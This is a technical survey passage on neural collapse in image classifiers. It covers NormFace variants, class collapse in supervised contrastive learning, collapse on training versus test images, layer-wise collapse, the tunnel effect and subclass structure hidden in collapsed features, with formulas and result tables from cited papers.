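*Neural Collapse by Design* treats collapse as a goal and reports that it improves transfer. The paper develops two variants of NormFace, which is essentially cosine softmax without biases. NormFace compares each image with all the class weight vectors. The first variant, NTCE, compares each class weight vector with all the images in the training batch, which usually provides more negative examples. But these negatives include other images of the same class, so the loss partly pushes those images away from their own class weight vector.

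The second variant, NONL, leaves them out. For an image $i$ with normalised features $u_i$, and with $\hat w_{y_i}$ the normalised weight vector of its class, the loss is

$$\ell_i=-\frac{\langle \hat w_{y_i},u_i\rangle}{\tau}+\log\sum_{j:\,y_j\neq y_i}\exp\!\left(\frac{\langle \hat w_{y_i},u_j\rangle}{\tau}\right).$$

The cosine between an image and its own class vector appears only in the first term, so the derivative of the loss with respect to that cosine is always $-1/\tau$. Unlike with NormFace, the pull toward the class vector therefore doesn't fade when the image is already well classified.

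The table compares these losses with cross-entropy and ETF+DR. ETF+DR is an earlier method that fixes the final layer as a simplex ETF and regresses each example's score for its own class onto a fixed target. The two collapse measures come from ResNet-18s on CIFAR-100 training images, and lower values mean more collapse. The transfer columns give linear-probe results for frozen encoders trained on a different source dataset.

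| Loss | Effective rank within classes | Distance between examples of a class | Mean over eight downstream datasets | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 96.4 | 1.05 | 67.0% | 25.9% |
| ETF+DR | 18.4 | 0.61 | 54.6% | 9.8% |
| NormFace | 13.6 | 0.06 | 68.7% | 29.7% |
| NTCE | 12.6 | 0.05 | 68.3% | 28.1% |
| NONL | 11.4 | 0.06 | 70.7% | 38.1% |

The effective rank here is the centred version, which doesn't measure the size of the variation, but the distances show that the three normalised losses shrink that too. NONL also had higher source accuracy than cross-entropy, with 73.6% against 72.1% on CIFAR-100 and 76.5% against 75.4% on ImageNet. It needs large batches for this, and reached only 75.0% on ImageNet with a batch size of 2,048.

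These results show that a loss can collapse classes strongly and still transfer better than cross-entropy, but they don't show that collapse causes the better transfer. ETF+DR collapses classes more than cross-entropy by both measures and transfers much worse. Like squared error in the ImageNet comparison, it regresses scores onto fixed targets. NONL transfers better than NormFace, although their within-class distances are the same on CIFAR-100 and NONL's is slightly larger on CIFAR-10 (0.16 against 0.14), so something other than the amount of collapse must account for at least part of NONL's advantage.

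The NormFace result conflicts more directly with the findings of Kornblith and colleagues, who tested almost the same loss, cosine softmax. On Cars, they found that it did 24 percentage points worse than cross-entropy, whereas NormFace did 4 points better in *Neural Collapse by Design*. Temperature does not explain the conflict, because *Neural Collapse by Design* used 0.1 or 0.2 on its ImageNet datasets. Both values are higher than any in the earlier sweep, where higher temperatures made transfer worse.

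The paper's explanation is that collapse harms only coarse-to-fine transfer, where the new task divides the source classes into finer ones, and that its experiments did not test this case. But Kornblith and colleagues also trained on ImageNet classes and probed frozen features on separate datasets, six of which are used in both studies.

The conflict more likely comes from how the encoders were trained. Cross-entropy reaches only 67.0% on Pets in the newer study, below the 71.2% that an ImageNet network achieves without a probe. This suggests that the encoders were trained on the 100-class subset of ImageNet that the paper also uses. They were also trained for 500 epochs, compared with 146 for the earlier cross-entropy networks. With fewer source classes and longer training, cross-entropy itself may have discarded much of the detail that gave it an advantage in the earlier comparison.

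## Why does supervised contrastive learning collapse classes, and what prevents it?

Supervised contrastive learning trains an encoder without a classifier. Its loss compares images with one another instead of with a weight vector for each class, pulling images with the same label together and pushing all others apart. The loss is lowest when the encoder maps all images in a class to a single point, which is called class collapse. Adding a second loss that separates individual images can prevent this, and an exact formula gives the weight it needs for an idealised encoder. The benefit for transfer ranges from about 1 to 25 percentage points, depending on the task.

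### The two contrastive losses

Supervised contrastive learning extends self-supervised contrastive learning, which uses no labels. Both methods make two randomly cropped and recoloured versions, called views, of each image in a batch. The encoder turns each view into a feature vector, and a small network called the projector maps this to a shorter vector $z$, scaled to length one. In *Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020) use encoder features with 2,048 dimensions and a $z$ with 128. After training, they discard the projector and fit a linear probe to the encoder's features.

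For view $i$, let $j(i)$ be the other view of the same image and $A(i)$ all other views in the batch. With temperature $\tau$, the self-supervised loss is

$$\ell_i^{\text{self}}=-\log\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z_{j(i)}/\tau)}{\sum_{a\in A(i)}\exp(z_i\cdot z_a/\tau)}.$$

Reducing the self-supervised contrastive loss brings the representations of two views of an image closer together and pushes them away from those of all other images, including images of the same class. It separates two photographs of huskies just as it separates a husky from a lorry.

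The supervised version treats every other view with the same label as a match, or positive. If $P(i)$ is the set of these views, the loss is

$$\ell_i^{\text{sup}}=-\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)}\log\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z_p/\tau)}{\sum_{a\in A(i)}\exp(z_i\cdot z_a/\tau)}.$$

If the label is "dog", the loss now pulls a husky and a poodle together. The gradient is strongest for the most distant members of the class, because positive $p$ pulls on $i$ in proportion to $1/|P(i)|-q_{ip}$, where $q_{ip}$ is the fraction in the formula, $p$'s share of the denominator. That share is close to zero when $p$ is far from $i$.

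### Why one point per class is optimal

A short calculation shows that the best arrangement is a single point per class. Take a batch that contains $C$ classes with $n$ images each, and for simplicity one view per image. Let $s$ be the average cosine between different images of the same class and $t$ the average between images of different classes. By Jensen's inequality, the average supervised loss is at least

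$$\log\left(n-1+(C-1)\,n\,e^{(t-s)/\tau}\right),$$

so a low loss requires $t$ to be far below $s$. As in the bound for the simplex ETF, the sum of all the vectors cannot have a negative squared length, which limits how low $t$ can go:

$$t\ge-\frac{1+(n-1)s}{(C-1)n}.$$

Raising $s$ therefore lowers the loss directly and also lets $t$ fall further, which lowers the loss again. The loss is lowest when $s=1$ and $t=-1/(C-1)$. All images of a class then have the same vector, and the class vectors form a simplex ETF.

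Graf, Hofer and colleagues (2021), in *Dissecting Supervised Contrastive Learning*, prove this for training in small batches. This case is harder because the best arrangement for a single batch depends on how many images of each class it contains, so their proof adds up the loss over all possible batches. It assumes classes of equal size, at least $C-1$ dimensions, no projector and an encoder that can produce any arrangement, much like the unconstrained features model.

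They then trained ResNet-18s without a projector on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On the training images, the penultimate features were at smaller angles to their class means with the supervised contrastive loss than with cross-entropy. On CIFAR-10, the class means were closer together than the theorem predicts, probably because this encoder ends in a ReLU, so its features are never negative and no two of them can be more than 90 degrees apart.

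Two papers from 2026 extend the theory to classes of unequal size. *Rethinking Representation Geometry in Supervised Contrastive Learning under Long-Tailed Data* derives a lower bound on the loss that depends only on the sizes and means of the classes, and proves that the loss equals this bound only when every class has collapsed. *Optimal Representations for Generalized Contrastive Learning with Imbalanced Datasets* shows that classes also collapse at the optimum, and that all classes rarer than a certain threshold share a single mean, which makes their features indistinguishable.

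### Coarse-to-fine transfer

Coarse-to-fine transfer directly tests whether an encoder trained on coarse labels keeps the differences within each class, by fitting a linear probe for the finer classes. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2022) ran this test on five datasets in *Perfectly Balanced*. The coarse labels were "animal" and "vehicle" for CIFAR-10, and digits below five and digits five and above for MNIST. CIFAR-100 has 20 standard coarse classes, and TinyImageNet had 67 coarse classes for its 200 fine ones.

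To prevent collapse, they add a class-conditional term to a variant of the supervised contrastive loss. With $z_i'$ the vector of an augmented version of image $i$, the term is

$$\ell_i^{\text{cond}}=-\log\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z_i'/\tau)}{\sum_{p\in P(i)}\exp(z_i\cdot z_p/\tau)}.$$

This term resembles the self-supervised loss, but its denominator contains only images of the same class. It therefore pushes the features of a husky image away from those of other dog images, while images of lorries have no effect on it. Chen and colleagues prove that for two classes and a range of weights above two thirds, a spread-out arrangement has a lower combined loss than either full collapse or a uniform spread over the whole sphere.

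Spread alone is not enough for good transfer. If the encoder can produce any arrangement, swapping the positions of a husky and a poodle leaves the combined loss unchanged. The huskies could therefore be scattered at random among the other dogs, where a linear probe could not separate them. Chen and colleagues show that the error depends on how tightly each subclass clusters relative to the spread of the whole class. Data augmentation encourages such clusters, and removing augmentation lowered accuracy by 35.4 percentage points. They also tried adding features from an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct images, which in this case was trained to predict the coarse labels as well.

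The table gives the accuracy of the linear probes on the fine classes, in per cent. The last column is the mean of the five results.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, unequal classes | MNIST | TinyImageNet | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised contrastive | 51.8 | 56.1 | 49.8 | 95.4 | 43.9 | 59.4 |
| With class-conditional term | 77.1 | 58.7 | 53.5 | 98.5 | 45.8 | 66.7 |
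| With self-supervised loss | 77.6 | 55.7 | 48.0 | 98.6 | 46.1 | 65.2 |
| Self-supervised loss only | 77.6 | 60.5 | 56.4 | 98.4 | 44.9 | 67.6 |
| Autoencoder only | 71.4 | 62.9 | 58.7 | 98.7 | 47.1 | 67.8 |
| With class-conditional term and autoencoder | 79.1 | 65.0 | 59.7 | 99.0 | 49.6 | 70.5 |

The class-conditional term alone raised accuracy by an average of 7.3 points across five datasets, and the term and the autoencoder together raised it by 11.1 points. The term added 25.3 points on CIFAR-10 but an average of only 2.8 points on the other four datasets. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 to the number of coarse classes, since two are easier to collapse than 20.

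Two methods that don't use labels did better than the class-conditional term on most of the five datasets. The self-supervised loss alone did better on three, and the autoencoder alone did better on four. However, this test favors methods that ignore the coarse labels, because it doesn't measure accuracy on the coarse classes.

Even plain supervised contrastive training was far from full collapse. If every coarse class were a single point, the probe would give all its images the same label and could get only one fine class right per coarse class. Its accuracy would be 20% on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and about the same on MNIST, compared with the 51.8%, 56.1% and 95.4% in the table. All these networks were also trained with a cross-entropy output, dropout and label smoothing, so the contrastive loss was not the only influence on their features.

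### Why collapse can carry over to new images

Graf and colleagues' theorem concerns training images, but coarse-to-fine transfer depends on new ones. In *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023) prove that collapse can differ completely between training and new images for a linear encoder with far more input dimensions than training examples.

A small example shows how. Suppose that the training set contains a fluffy dog and a smooth-haired dog, with a fluffiness of +1 and −1. Each image also has some noise of size 0.1, the first in coordinate $a$ and the second in coordinate $b$. An encoder that gives fluffiness a weight of 1, $a$ a weight of −10 and $b$ a weight of 10 outputs zero for both dogs:

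$$1-10\cdot0.1=0,\qquad -1+10\cdot0.1=0.$$

The training images collapse only because the encoder uses each image's own noise to cancel the difference in fluffiness. For new dogs with noise in other coordinates, the outputs are +1 and −1, which a probe can easily separate.

An encoder that gives all three inputs a weight of zero collapses the training images just as well, with much smaller weights. Xue and colleagues prove that, among encoders with the lowest loss, the one with the smallest weights also loses the subclass information on new images, exactly or almost exactly depending on the data. Their analysis uses the spectral contrastive loss, which replaces the logarithms and exponentials with squares.

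Xue and colleagues conjecture that gradient descent's tendency to find simple solutions causes class collapse in practice. They have not proved that gradient descent ends at the solution with the smallest weights. They do prove that, under certain conditions, the linear encoder learns the subclasses early in training, but in simulations it later lost them.

A ResNet-18 behaved the same way. Xue and colleagues trained it on the 20 coarse classes of CIFAR-100 with Khosla and colleagues' supervised contrastive loss, then fitted linear probes for the 100 fine classes to its embeddings of test images. Fine-class accuracy rose for about 200 epochs and then fell, while coarse accuracy never fell. In a related experiment, fine-class accuracy ended at 26.1%, slightly above the 20% expected from a fully collapsed network. A loss weighted 80% supervised and 20% self-supervised reached 41.4%.

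The 26.1% is much lower than the 56.1% that Chen and colleagues report for the same coarse and fine classes. The two training recipes differed, including in Chen and colleagues' use of the additional cross-entropy output, so the name of the loss alone does not determine how much detail survives.

### How much self-supervision prevents collapse?

Lee, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning*, calculate how the mixture of the two losses determines the variation within classes. They minimise

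$$L=(1-\alpha)L_{\text{sup}}+\alpha L_{\text{self}},$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight of the self-supervised part. Here $L_{\text{sup}}$ matches only different images of the same class, and $L_{\text{self}}$ matches only views of the same image. Both losses have the same denominator, which sums over all views in the batch, including view $i$ itself.

**The family of best arrangements.** For every $\alpha$, the arrangement with the lowest loss has a single cosine $s$ between different images of the same class and a single cosine $t$ between images of different classes. The value of $t$ is the lowest that $s$ allows, as in the calculation above. One number therefore describes the whole arrangement. Lee and colleagues call it $\delta$, with

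$$s=1-\delta^2\frac{Cn}{Cn-1},\qquad 0\le\delta\le1.$$

Each class is a single point at $\delta=0$, while at $\delta=1$ all images are equally far apart, so their arrangement contains no information about the labels. The proof requires at least $Cn-1$ dimensions, but in a simulation with 100 images the results also held in 50 dimensions.

**The variance.** For an arrangement in this family, the average squared distance of a class's vectors from their mean is

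$$V=\delta^2\frac{C(n-1)}{Cn-1},$$

and the variance between the class means is $1-V$. The two always add up to one, so more variation within classes means less between them. The squared-distance ratio from earlier sections is $V/(1-V)$.

**The condition on $\alpha$.** Within the family, the loss is, up to a constant,

$$L(s)=\log\left(e^{1/\tau}+(n-1)e^{s/\tau}+(C-1)n\,e^{t/\tau}\right)-\frac{\alpha+(1-\alpha)s}{\tau}.$$

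This function is convex in $s$, so the classes collapse unless lowering $s$ slightly from 1 reduces the loss. Taking the derivative at $s=1$ shows that collapse does not occur exactly when

$$\alpha>\frac{Cn-1+E}{n(C-1+E)},\qquad E=\exp\left(\frac{C}{(C-1)\tau}\right).$$

When the classes have collapsed, an image of the same class adds $E$ times as much to the denominator as an image of another class. At a low temperature, $E$ is large and the denominator comes almost entirely from the image's own class. Spreading that class out is then the best way to reduce the denominator, so a small $\alpha$ is enough to prevent collapse.

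With many images per class, the condition becomes $\alpha>C/(C-1+E)$. For ten classes and a temperature of 0.5, $E$ is about 9.23, so $\alpha$ must be above $10/18.23\approx0.549$. At a temperature of 0.9, $E$ is about 3.44, so the threshold rises to $10/12.44\approx0.804$. An equal mixture of the two losses would collapse the classes at both temperatures. It avoids collapse only at temperatures below about 0.46 with ten classes, or about 0.145 with 1,000 classes. The common choice of 0.1 is below both limits.

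At low temperatures the threshold approaches $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of images per class. When Lee and colleagues compared the theory with ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10, they counted the images per class in a batch (10, 50 or 200) rather than in the dataset, and the variance they measured on the training images matched the formula. Smaller batches therefore need a larger $\alpha$. At a temperature of 0.1, the threshold is about 0.005 for 200 images per class but 0.1 for ten.

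### How much does avoiding collapse help?

Lee and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, at a temperature of 0.1. They measured the variance $V$ on the training images and fitted linear probes on eleven downstream datasets. The table gives $V$, the mean accuracy over all eleven datasets, and the results for birds (CUB-200), food (Food-101) and pets.

| $\alpha$ | $V$ | Mean accuracy | CUB-200 | Food-101 | Pets |
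|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.014 | 68.00% | 36.05% | 57.98% | 79.05% |
| 0.2 | 0.021 | 68.16% | 35.45% | 59.26% | 80.09% |
| 0.4 | 0.078 | 68.42% | 37.35% | 59.78% | 79.56% |
| 0.5 | 0.133 | 69.06% | 38.48% | 60.36% | 80.68% |
| 0.6 | 0.192 | 68.72% | 35.99% | 61.03% | 79.75% |
| 0.8 | 0.325 | 68.36% | 36.46% | 62.72% | 78.48% |
| 1 | 0.830 | 63.06% | 30.40% | 62.02% | 67.60% |

The measured variances fit the theory reasonably well. The batches contained 256 images, or about 2.6 per class, which puts the threshold for $\alpha$ at roughly 0.39. The variance is close to zero at $\alpha = 0$ and $0.2$ and starts to rise at $0.4$. The threshold is approximate because the number of images per class varied from batch to batch.

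Avoiding collapse raised mean accuracy by about one percentage point, from 68.00% at $\alpha=0$ to 69.06% at $\alpha=0.5$. Leaving out the supervised loss lowered it by six points compared with the best mixture. On Food-101, training without the supervised loss gave accuracy four points higher than training without the self-supervised loss, but on Pets it gave accuracy more than eleven points lower.

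Other tests showed even smaller gains. Average accuracy in few-shot classification with five examples per class rose from 68.48% at $\alpha=0$ to 68.99% at $\alpha=0.5$. Object detection with fine-tuning barely benefited, with an average precision of 53.21 at $\alpha=0$, 53.27 at 0.2 and 53.09 at 0.5.

The effect may be small partly because Lee and colleagues measured variance in the projector's output, but measured accuracy with probes fitted to the encoder's features. A variance of 0.014 therefore shows that the projector's output had nearly collapsed, not that the encoder's features had. This network's 68.00% accuracy suggests that its encoder's features retained much of the variation that the downstream tasks needed.

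The task also matters. Chen and colleagues tested classes that subdivide the training classes, so telling them apart required the differences that the supervised loss removes. In most of the eleven datasets, the classes don't subdivide those of ImageNet-100. The best amount of variance also differs between settings. It was between roughly 0.4 and 0.8 when Lee and colleagues transferred encoders from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, compared with 0.133 on ImageNet-100.

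### The dispute over the class-conditional term

Lee and colleagues recommend the ordinary self-supervised loss instead of Chen and colleagues' class-conditional term. The class-conditional term does not compare images across classes, so on its own it can reach its minimum when all the class means coincide. Two images of the same class then have a cosine of $-1/(n-1)$ and two images of different classes a cosine of 0, so a husky would be slightly closer to a lorry than to another dog. The self-supervised loss avoids this because it also pushes different classes apart.

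The objection applies to the term used alone. In the combined loss, the supervised part works against such an arrangement. The difference was small on ImageNet-100, where mean transfer accuracy was 68.84% with the class-conditional term and 69.06% with the self-supervised loss, both at $\alpha=0.5$. The original loss of Khosla and colleagues reached 68.37%.

The coarse-to-fine results do not support a general preference for the self-supervised loss either. It beat the class-conditional term by at most half a point on CIFAR-10, MNIST and TinyImageNet, and trailed it by 3.0 and 5.5 points on the two versions of CIFAR-100.

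## How complete is the collapse in real networks?

Collapse in real networks is usually partial. It is strongest on training images, in the last layers and after very long training. Features of new images vary more within each class, and in some networks trained for the usual length, features hardly collapse. Even features that look collapsed can contain enough variation to tell subclasses apart.

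### Training images and new images

Most of the theory above concerns training images, but transfer depends on what the encoder does to new ones. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, therefore define collapse separately for the two. Their definitions describe where the penultimate features end up if training continues indefinitely:

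- Train collapse: the features of all training images in a class converge to a single point, and each class has a different point.
- Weak test collapse: the features of every new image converge to one of $C$ points, where $C$ is the number of classes, but not necessarily to the point for its own class.
- Strong test collapse: the features of every new image converge to the point for its most probable class.

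Both kinds of test collapse are defined to hold for training sets of any size, which makes the strong kind infeasible. A network trained on ten images would have to map every new photograph of a dog to the dog point, so its features would give the best possible classification. Weak test collapse permits mistakes, but the network still has to map a continuous range of possible images to $C$ points. Such a network can be built by adding layers that replace the features with the network's predicted class, but Hui and colleagues consider it unlikely that standard training would produce one.

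They tested this with ResNets, DenseNets and VGGs on MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10, using cross-entropy and no augmentation. Each network trained for 80,000 steps with batches of 128 images, which is about 205 epochs on CIFAR-10, and reached a training loss below $10^{-5}$. They measured train and strong test collapse by the squared-distance ratio of the penultimate features at the end of training. For weak test collapse, they replaced the class means with the centres of $C$ clusters found in the test features without labels.

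On training images, the ratio usually fell close to zero, with exceptions such as VGG on CIFAR-10 and STL-10. On test images, it did not become negligible for any dataset and architecture. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the weak measure ended lower than the strong one but stayed above zero.

Misclassified images can explain part of the gap. Suppose that ten class means form a simplex ETF and every test image lands exactly on one of them, but 5% land on a wrong one, chosen at random. The strong measure is then about 0.12, while the weak measure is zero because there are only ten distinct feature vectors. The weak measure actually observed was not zero, so the test images must also have scattered around the cluster centres.

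The size of the training set affects collapse on training images and on test images in opposite ways. When Hui and colleagues increased the number of CIFAR-10 training images from 12,500 to 50,000, the ratio for a ResNet-18 fell on test images but rose on training images. They point out that this comparison depends on stopping training at a finite time, here when the loss reached $10^{-6}$. They would expect the ratio on training images to reach zero for every training-set size if training continued indefinitely.

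Other researchers describe the same shrinking on new images as collapse. Galanti and colleagues, for example, give a bound on the CDNV that tightens as the training set grows. Hui and colleagues reply that a true collapse must reduce the variation to zero for a training set of fixed size. The answer also depends on the measure, since the VCI fell on test images in Xu and Liu's experiments but ignores the sideways spread that the squared-distance ratio includes. The results are compatible, because variation on new images shrinks but stays well above zero and usually above the level on training images.

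### Train collapse and test accuracy

Hui and colleagues conclude that collapse is mainly a result of optimisation and is a poor predictor of accuracy on new images. A network can collapse on its training set and still classify new images no better than chance. A network trained on each example at most once does not fit its training set closely enough to collapse, but it can classify new images as well as one that collapses.

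Papyan and colleagues nevertheless found that test accuracy usually rose during the terminal phase. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Demystifying the Generalization Behaviors When Neural Collapse Emerges*, offer an explanation based on margins. The margin between two classes is the smallest amount by which the correct class's score exceeds the other class's score on any training image of either class. Even after the network classifies every training image correctly, the smallest margin keeps growing, without limit, as the cross-entropy loss approaches zero. Gao and colleagues derive a bound on the error for new images, and this bound falls as the margins grow.

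This explanation is incomplete because a network can also increase its margins by scaling up its features and final weights, without changing any prediction. The bound applies to a fixed family of networks with bounded scores, so it tightens only if the margins grow faster than the scale of the network. Gao and colleagues also found that networks with perfect training accuracy and almost minimal loss can differ considerably in test accuracy, depending on which direction in feature space each class is assigned. Collapse on the training set alone therefore does not determine how well a network classifies new images.

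### More collapse and worse transfer

If features had fully collapsed on new images, a probe could get only one subclass per class right, as in the coarse-to-fine tests above. Hui and colleagues tested the effect of partial collapse in two experiments. They trained a fully connected network with three hidden layers to tell odd from even digits on 1,000 MNIST images, and a ResNet-18 to tell four kinds of animal from four kinds of vehicle on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images, each for 100,000 steps. They took snapshots from different points in training and fine-tuned each on the original classes, using 500 images for the ten digits and 10,000 for the eight CIFAR-10 classes. In both experiments, snapshots with a lower squared-distance ratio on the source training images reached lower test accuracy after fine-tuning.

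The more collapsed snapshots had generally also trained for longer, so the experiments don't separate collapse from other effects of long training. The MNIST test set had only 100 images, so a measured accuracy of 90% has a standard error of 3 percentage points. Even so, the differences survived fine-tuning, whereas in Kornblith and colleagues' experiments fine-tuning removed almost all the differences between losses. This may be because Hui and colleagues' downstream training sets were small, leaving less data from which to relearn lost distinctions.

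### Ordinary training lengths

Very long training can bring the training features close to full collapse. In *Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data* (2023), Hong and Ling trained several image classifiers for 1,000 epochs. On the training features, the logarithm of fuzziness divided by the number of classes ended near −10, so the ratio itself was about 0.00005 if the logarithm is natural. The exception was a VGG11 on CIFAR-10, at about −6. *MahaVar* (2026), a paper on detecting inputs unlike the training data, notes that the trend towards collapse appears well before training reaches this state.

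In some common settings, however, even the trend is weak. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, looked for collapse in four datasets that researchers use to study misleading correlations:

- Waterbirds, where most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land
- CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and very few of the blond people are men
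- CivilComments, where the task is to detect toxic comments and toxicity is correlated with mentions of demographic groups
- MultiNLI, where the task is to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and negations often occur in contradictions

Networks often fail on combinations of class and background that are rare in the training data, such as waterbirds on land. Refitting only the final layer on held-out data can help, and Hill and colleagues suspected that it helps because of collapse. If the training features collapsed to class means dominated by the common combinations, the original classifier would be biased, and refitting it on held-out features that had not collapsed could correct the bias.

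Their measurements did not support this. They fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50s on the two image datasets and BERT-Base, a pretrained language model, on the two text datasets. Fuzziness on the training set dropped in the first few epochs and then stayed roughly constant, even when training ran for more than three times the usual number of steps. At the end it was within a factor of ten of its value on held-out data. A small vision transformer, Swin-Tiny, behaved the same way on the two image datasets. Hill and colleagues concluded that refitting the last layer helps mainly when the held-out data contain a better balance of common and rare combinations.

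This result is unsurprising given the training settings. Hill and colleagues used AdamW with a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and a weight decay of $10^{-4}$, so the decay shrank the weights by at most one part in a billion per step, or 0.01% over 100,000 steps. If weight decay drives the late stage of collapse, as the theory above suggests, it was too weak here to have much effect. The result therefore applies to gentle fine-tuning of pretrained networks and does not show that training from scratch for a standard length would avoid collapse.

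The ResNet-50 features had 100,352 dimensions, the size of the network's output before it averages over $7\times7$ image positions. The averaged features that enter the final layer have only 2,048 dimensions and may be more collapsed.

Hill and colleagues estimated fuzziness from random vectors because the full covariance matrices would have needed about 150 gigabytes of memory. They argue that the relative error of this method falls as the number of features grows. But with two classes, the class means differ in only one direction, so the standard error is at least $\sqrt{2/K}$ of the true value for $K$ random vectors, however many features there are. For the ten vectors used on the image datasets, that is at least 45%. An error of this size would not hide a real collapse, which would lower fuzziness by orders of magnitude.

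### How the spread falls from layer to layer

Collapse also happens in layers before the last. In *Feature learning in deep classifiers through Intermediate Neural Collapse*, Rangamani, Lindegaard and colleagues (2023) measured the within-class share of the total variance, $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_W/\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_T$, in every layer. They trained fully connected networks, convolutional networks and ResNets on MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN for up to 350 epochs. On the training images, the share fell with depth and stayed below about 0.2 from a certain layer onwards. Rangamani and colleagues call these layers collapsed.

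This is a much weaker standard than full collapse. A share of 0.2 corresponds to a squared-distance ratio of 0.25, which is the value in both four-point examples used earlier to compare the measures. But in these layers, choosing the nearest class mean already gave about the same accuracy as the whole network.

The collapsed layers also seem to do little that is specific to the dataset. In ten-layer fully connected networks on MNIST and FashionMNIST, Rangamani and colleagues replaced the weights of layers 7 to 10 with fixed simplex ETFs and trained only the layers below. Accuracy dropped only when they also fixed layers further down.

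In *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, Parker, Onal and colleagues (2023) found that the fuzziness of the training features fell steadily over the shallower layers and then levelled off, while the angles between class means kept widening up to the last layer. They tested a six-layer fully connected network, a VGG11 and a ResNet-18, all trained with squared error. On MNIST and SVHN, the nearest-mean rule agreed with the full network's predictions well before the last layer, but on CIFAR-100 it did so only in the final layers.

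CIFAR-100 was also an exception for the spread itself, which did not fall significantly during training. This probably isn't true of CIFAR-100 in general. *Topological Neural Collapse* (Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto, 2026) trained a fully connected network of the same depth and width on CIFAR-100 for 300 epochs, also with squared error. The fuzziness of its last hidden layer on the training set, divided by the number of classes, fell from 48.1 to 0.0013.

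In a preliminary experiment, Hui and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers on 1,000 MNIST images. The last hidden layer collapsed first and furthest, the layer before it collapsed later and less completely, and the first layer changed least. They call this cascading collapse, but the evidence is a single small experiment, and it doesn't show whether the earlier layers would eventually collapse completely.

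### The tunnel effect

Late layers can keep compressing features after earlier layers have mostly separated the classes. In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) call the early layers the extractor and the late ones the tunnel. They fitted a linear probe for the source classes to every layer and placed the start of the tunnel at the first layer whose probe reached 95% of the network's final accuracy.

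| Network | Layers | Source dataset | Tunnel begins at layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 13 | CIFAR-10 | 4 |
| VGG-19 | 19 | CIFAR-10 | 7 |
| VGG-19 | 19 | CIFAR-100 | 8 |
| VGG-19 | 19 | CINIC-10 | 7 |
| ResNet-34 | 34 | CIFAR-10 | 20 |
| ResNet-34 | 34 | CIFAR-100 | 29 |
| ResNet-34 | 34 | CINIC-10 | 17 |

Tunnels were longer in networks trained on fewer classes, while the number of training images made little difference. The VGG-19's tunnel began at the same layer for CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10, which both have ten classes, although CINIC-10 has far more images. When a fully connected network was made deeper, its tunnel still began at layer 4, so the added layers only lengthened the tunnel. ResNets had shorter tunnels than the other architectures.

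Inside the tunnel of a VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10, the variance within classes fell and the distances between class means grew. The rank of the features, meaning the number of directions with substantial variance, dropped to about the number of classes. This drop occurred within the first 75 training steps, much earlier than neural collapse. Low rank is different from neural collapse because features confined to a few directions can still vary a lot within each class.

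The compression made the features worse for other data. Masarczyk and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, then fitted probes to each layer to classify ten CIFAR-100 classes. Accuracy usually peaked at the last layer before the tunnel, then declined along with the rank. Someone who needs frozen features for a new task may therefore do better with an earlier layer than with the penultimate one.

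In one experiment, a VGG-19 learned five CIFAR-10 classes and then the other five, and its accuracy on the first five fell from 92.0% to 50.8%. Fitting a new classifier for the first task on top of the tunnel raised accuracy only to 56.1%, while fitting it directly to the extractor's output raised it to 74.4%. The extractor had kept much of the information about the first task, but a linear classifier could no longer recover it from the tunnel's output.

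A trained network still relies on its tunnel. When Masarczyk and colleagues reset the tunnel's weights to their initial values after training, accuracy fell sharply. This is consistent with Rangamani and colleagues' results with fixed layers, because those layers were fixed from the start and the lower layers could adapt to them. The evidence for tunnels comes from datasets of small images with at most 100 classes, so it is less clear how long tunnels are in networks trained on larger and more varied data.

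### Subclasses hidden in collapsed features

Yang and colleagues examined what structure remains in features that count as collapsed. They merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five pairs without regard to meaning, such as aeroplanes with dogs and cats with ships, and trained a ResNet-18 on the five labels. Fuzziness and the arrangement of the class means both indicated neural collapse on the training set. But within a merged class, the features of two images from the same original class were still closer together, on average, than those of two images from different original classes.

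To recover the original classes, they first mapped the penultimate features of each pair to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that keeps neighbouring points close together. They then split each pair into two clusters, used the clusters as labels, and fitted a linear probe to the original penultimate features. This probe reached the 93% test accuracy mentioned at the start. The method requires the number of classes in each label, but it uses the original labels only at the end, to match clusters with class names.

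The structure was still visible after 1,000 epochs. It also appeared when Yang and colleagues instead split each CIFAR-10 class randomly in two. The features first formed ten clusters based on the content of the images, then moved towards the 20 that the labels required. At the end of training, the two halves of a class were still closer to each other than to other classes.

How much structure survives depends on how different the subclasses look. With the 20 standard coarse classes of CIFAR-100, a ResNet-18's features for bicycles and motorcycles overlapped, as did those for crabs and lobsters, but bicycles and motorcycles stayed separate from buses, pickup trucks and trains. When Yang and colleagues instead merged the 100 classes at random, the subclasses were much better separated. The 93% therefore probably overstates how much could be recovered from a realistic label such as "dog", because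 dogs resemble one another more than they resemble aeroplanes.

The hidden structure appeared in ResNets and DenseNets but not in VGGs, and some combinations of learning rate and weight decay preserved it better than others. Yang and colleagues also prove that a network with one hidden layer, trained on four well-separated Gaussian clusters with only two labels, can keep clusters with the same label separate. The proof covers a limited training time and requires specific conditions on the data.

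### When small variation is usable

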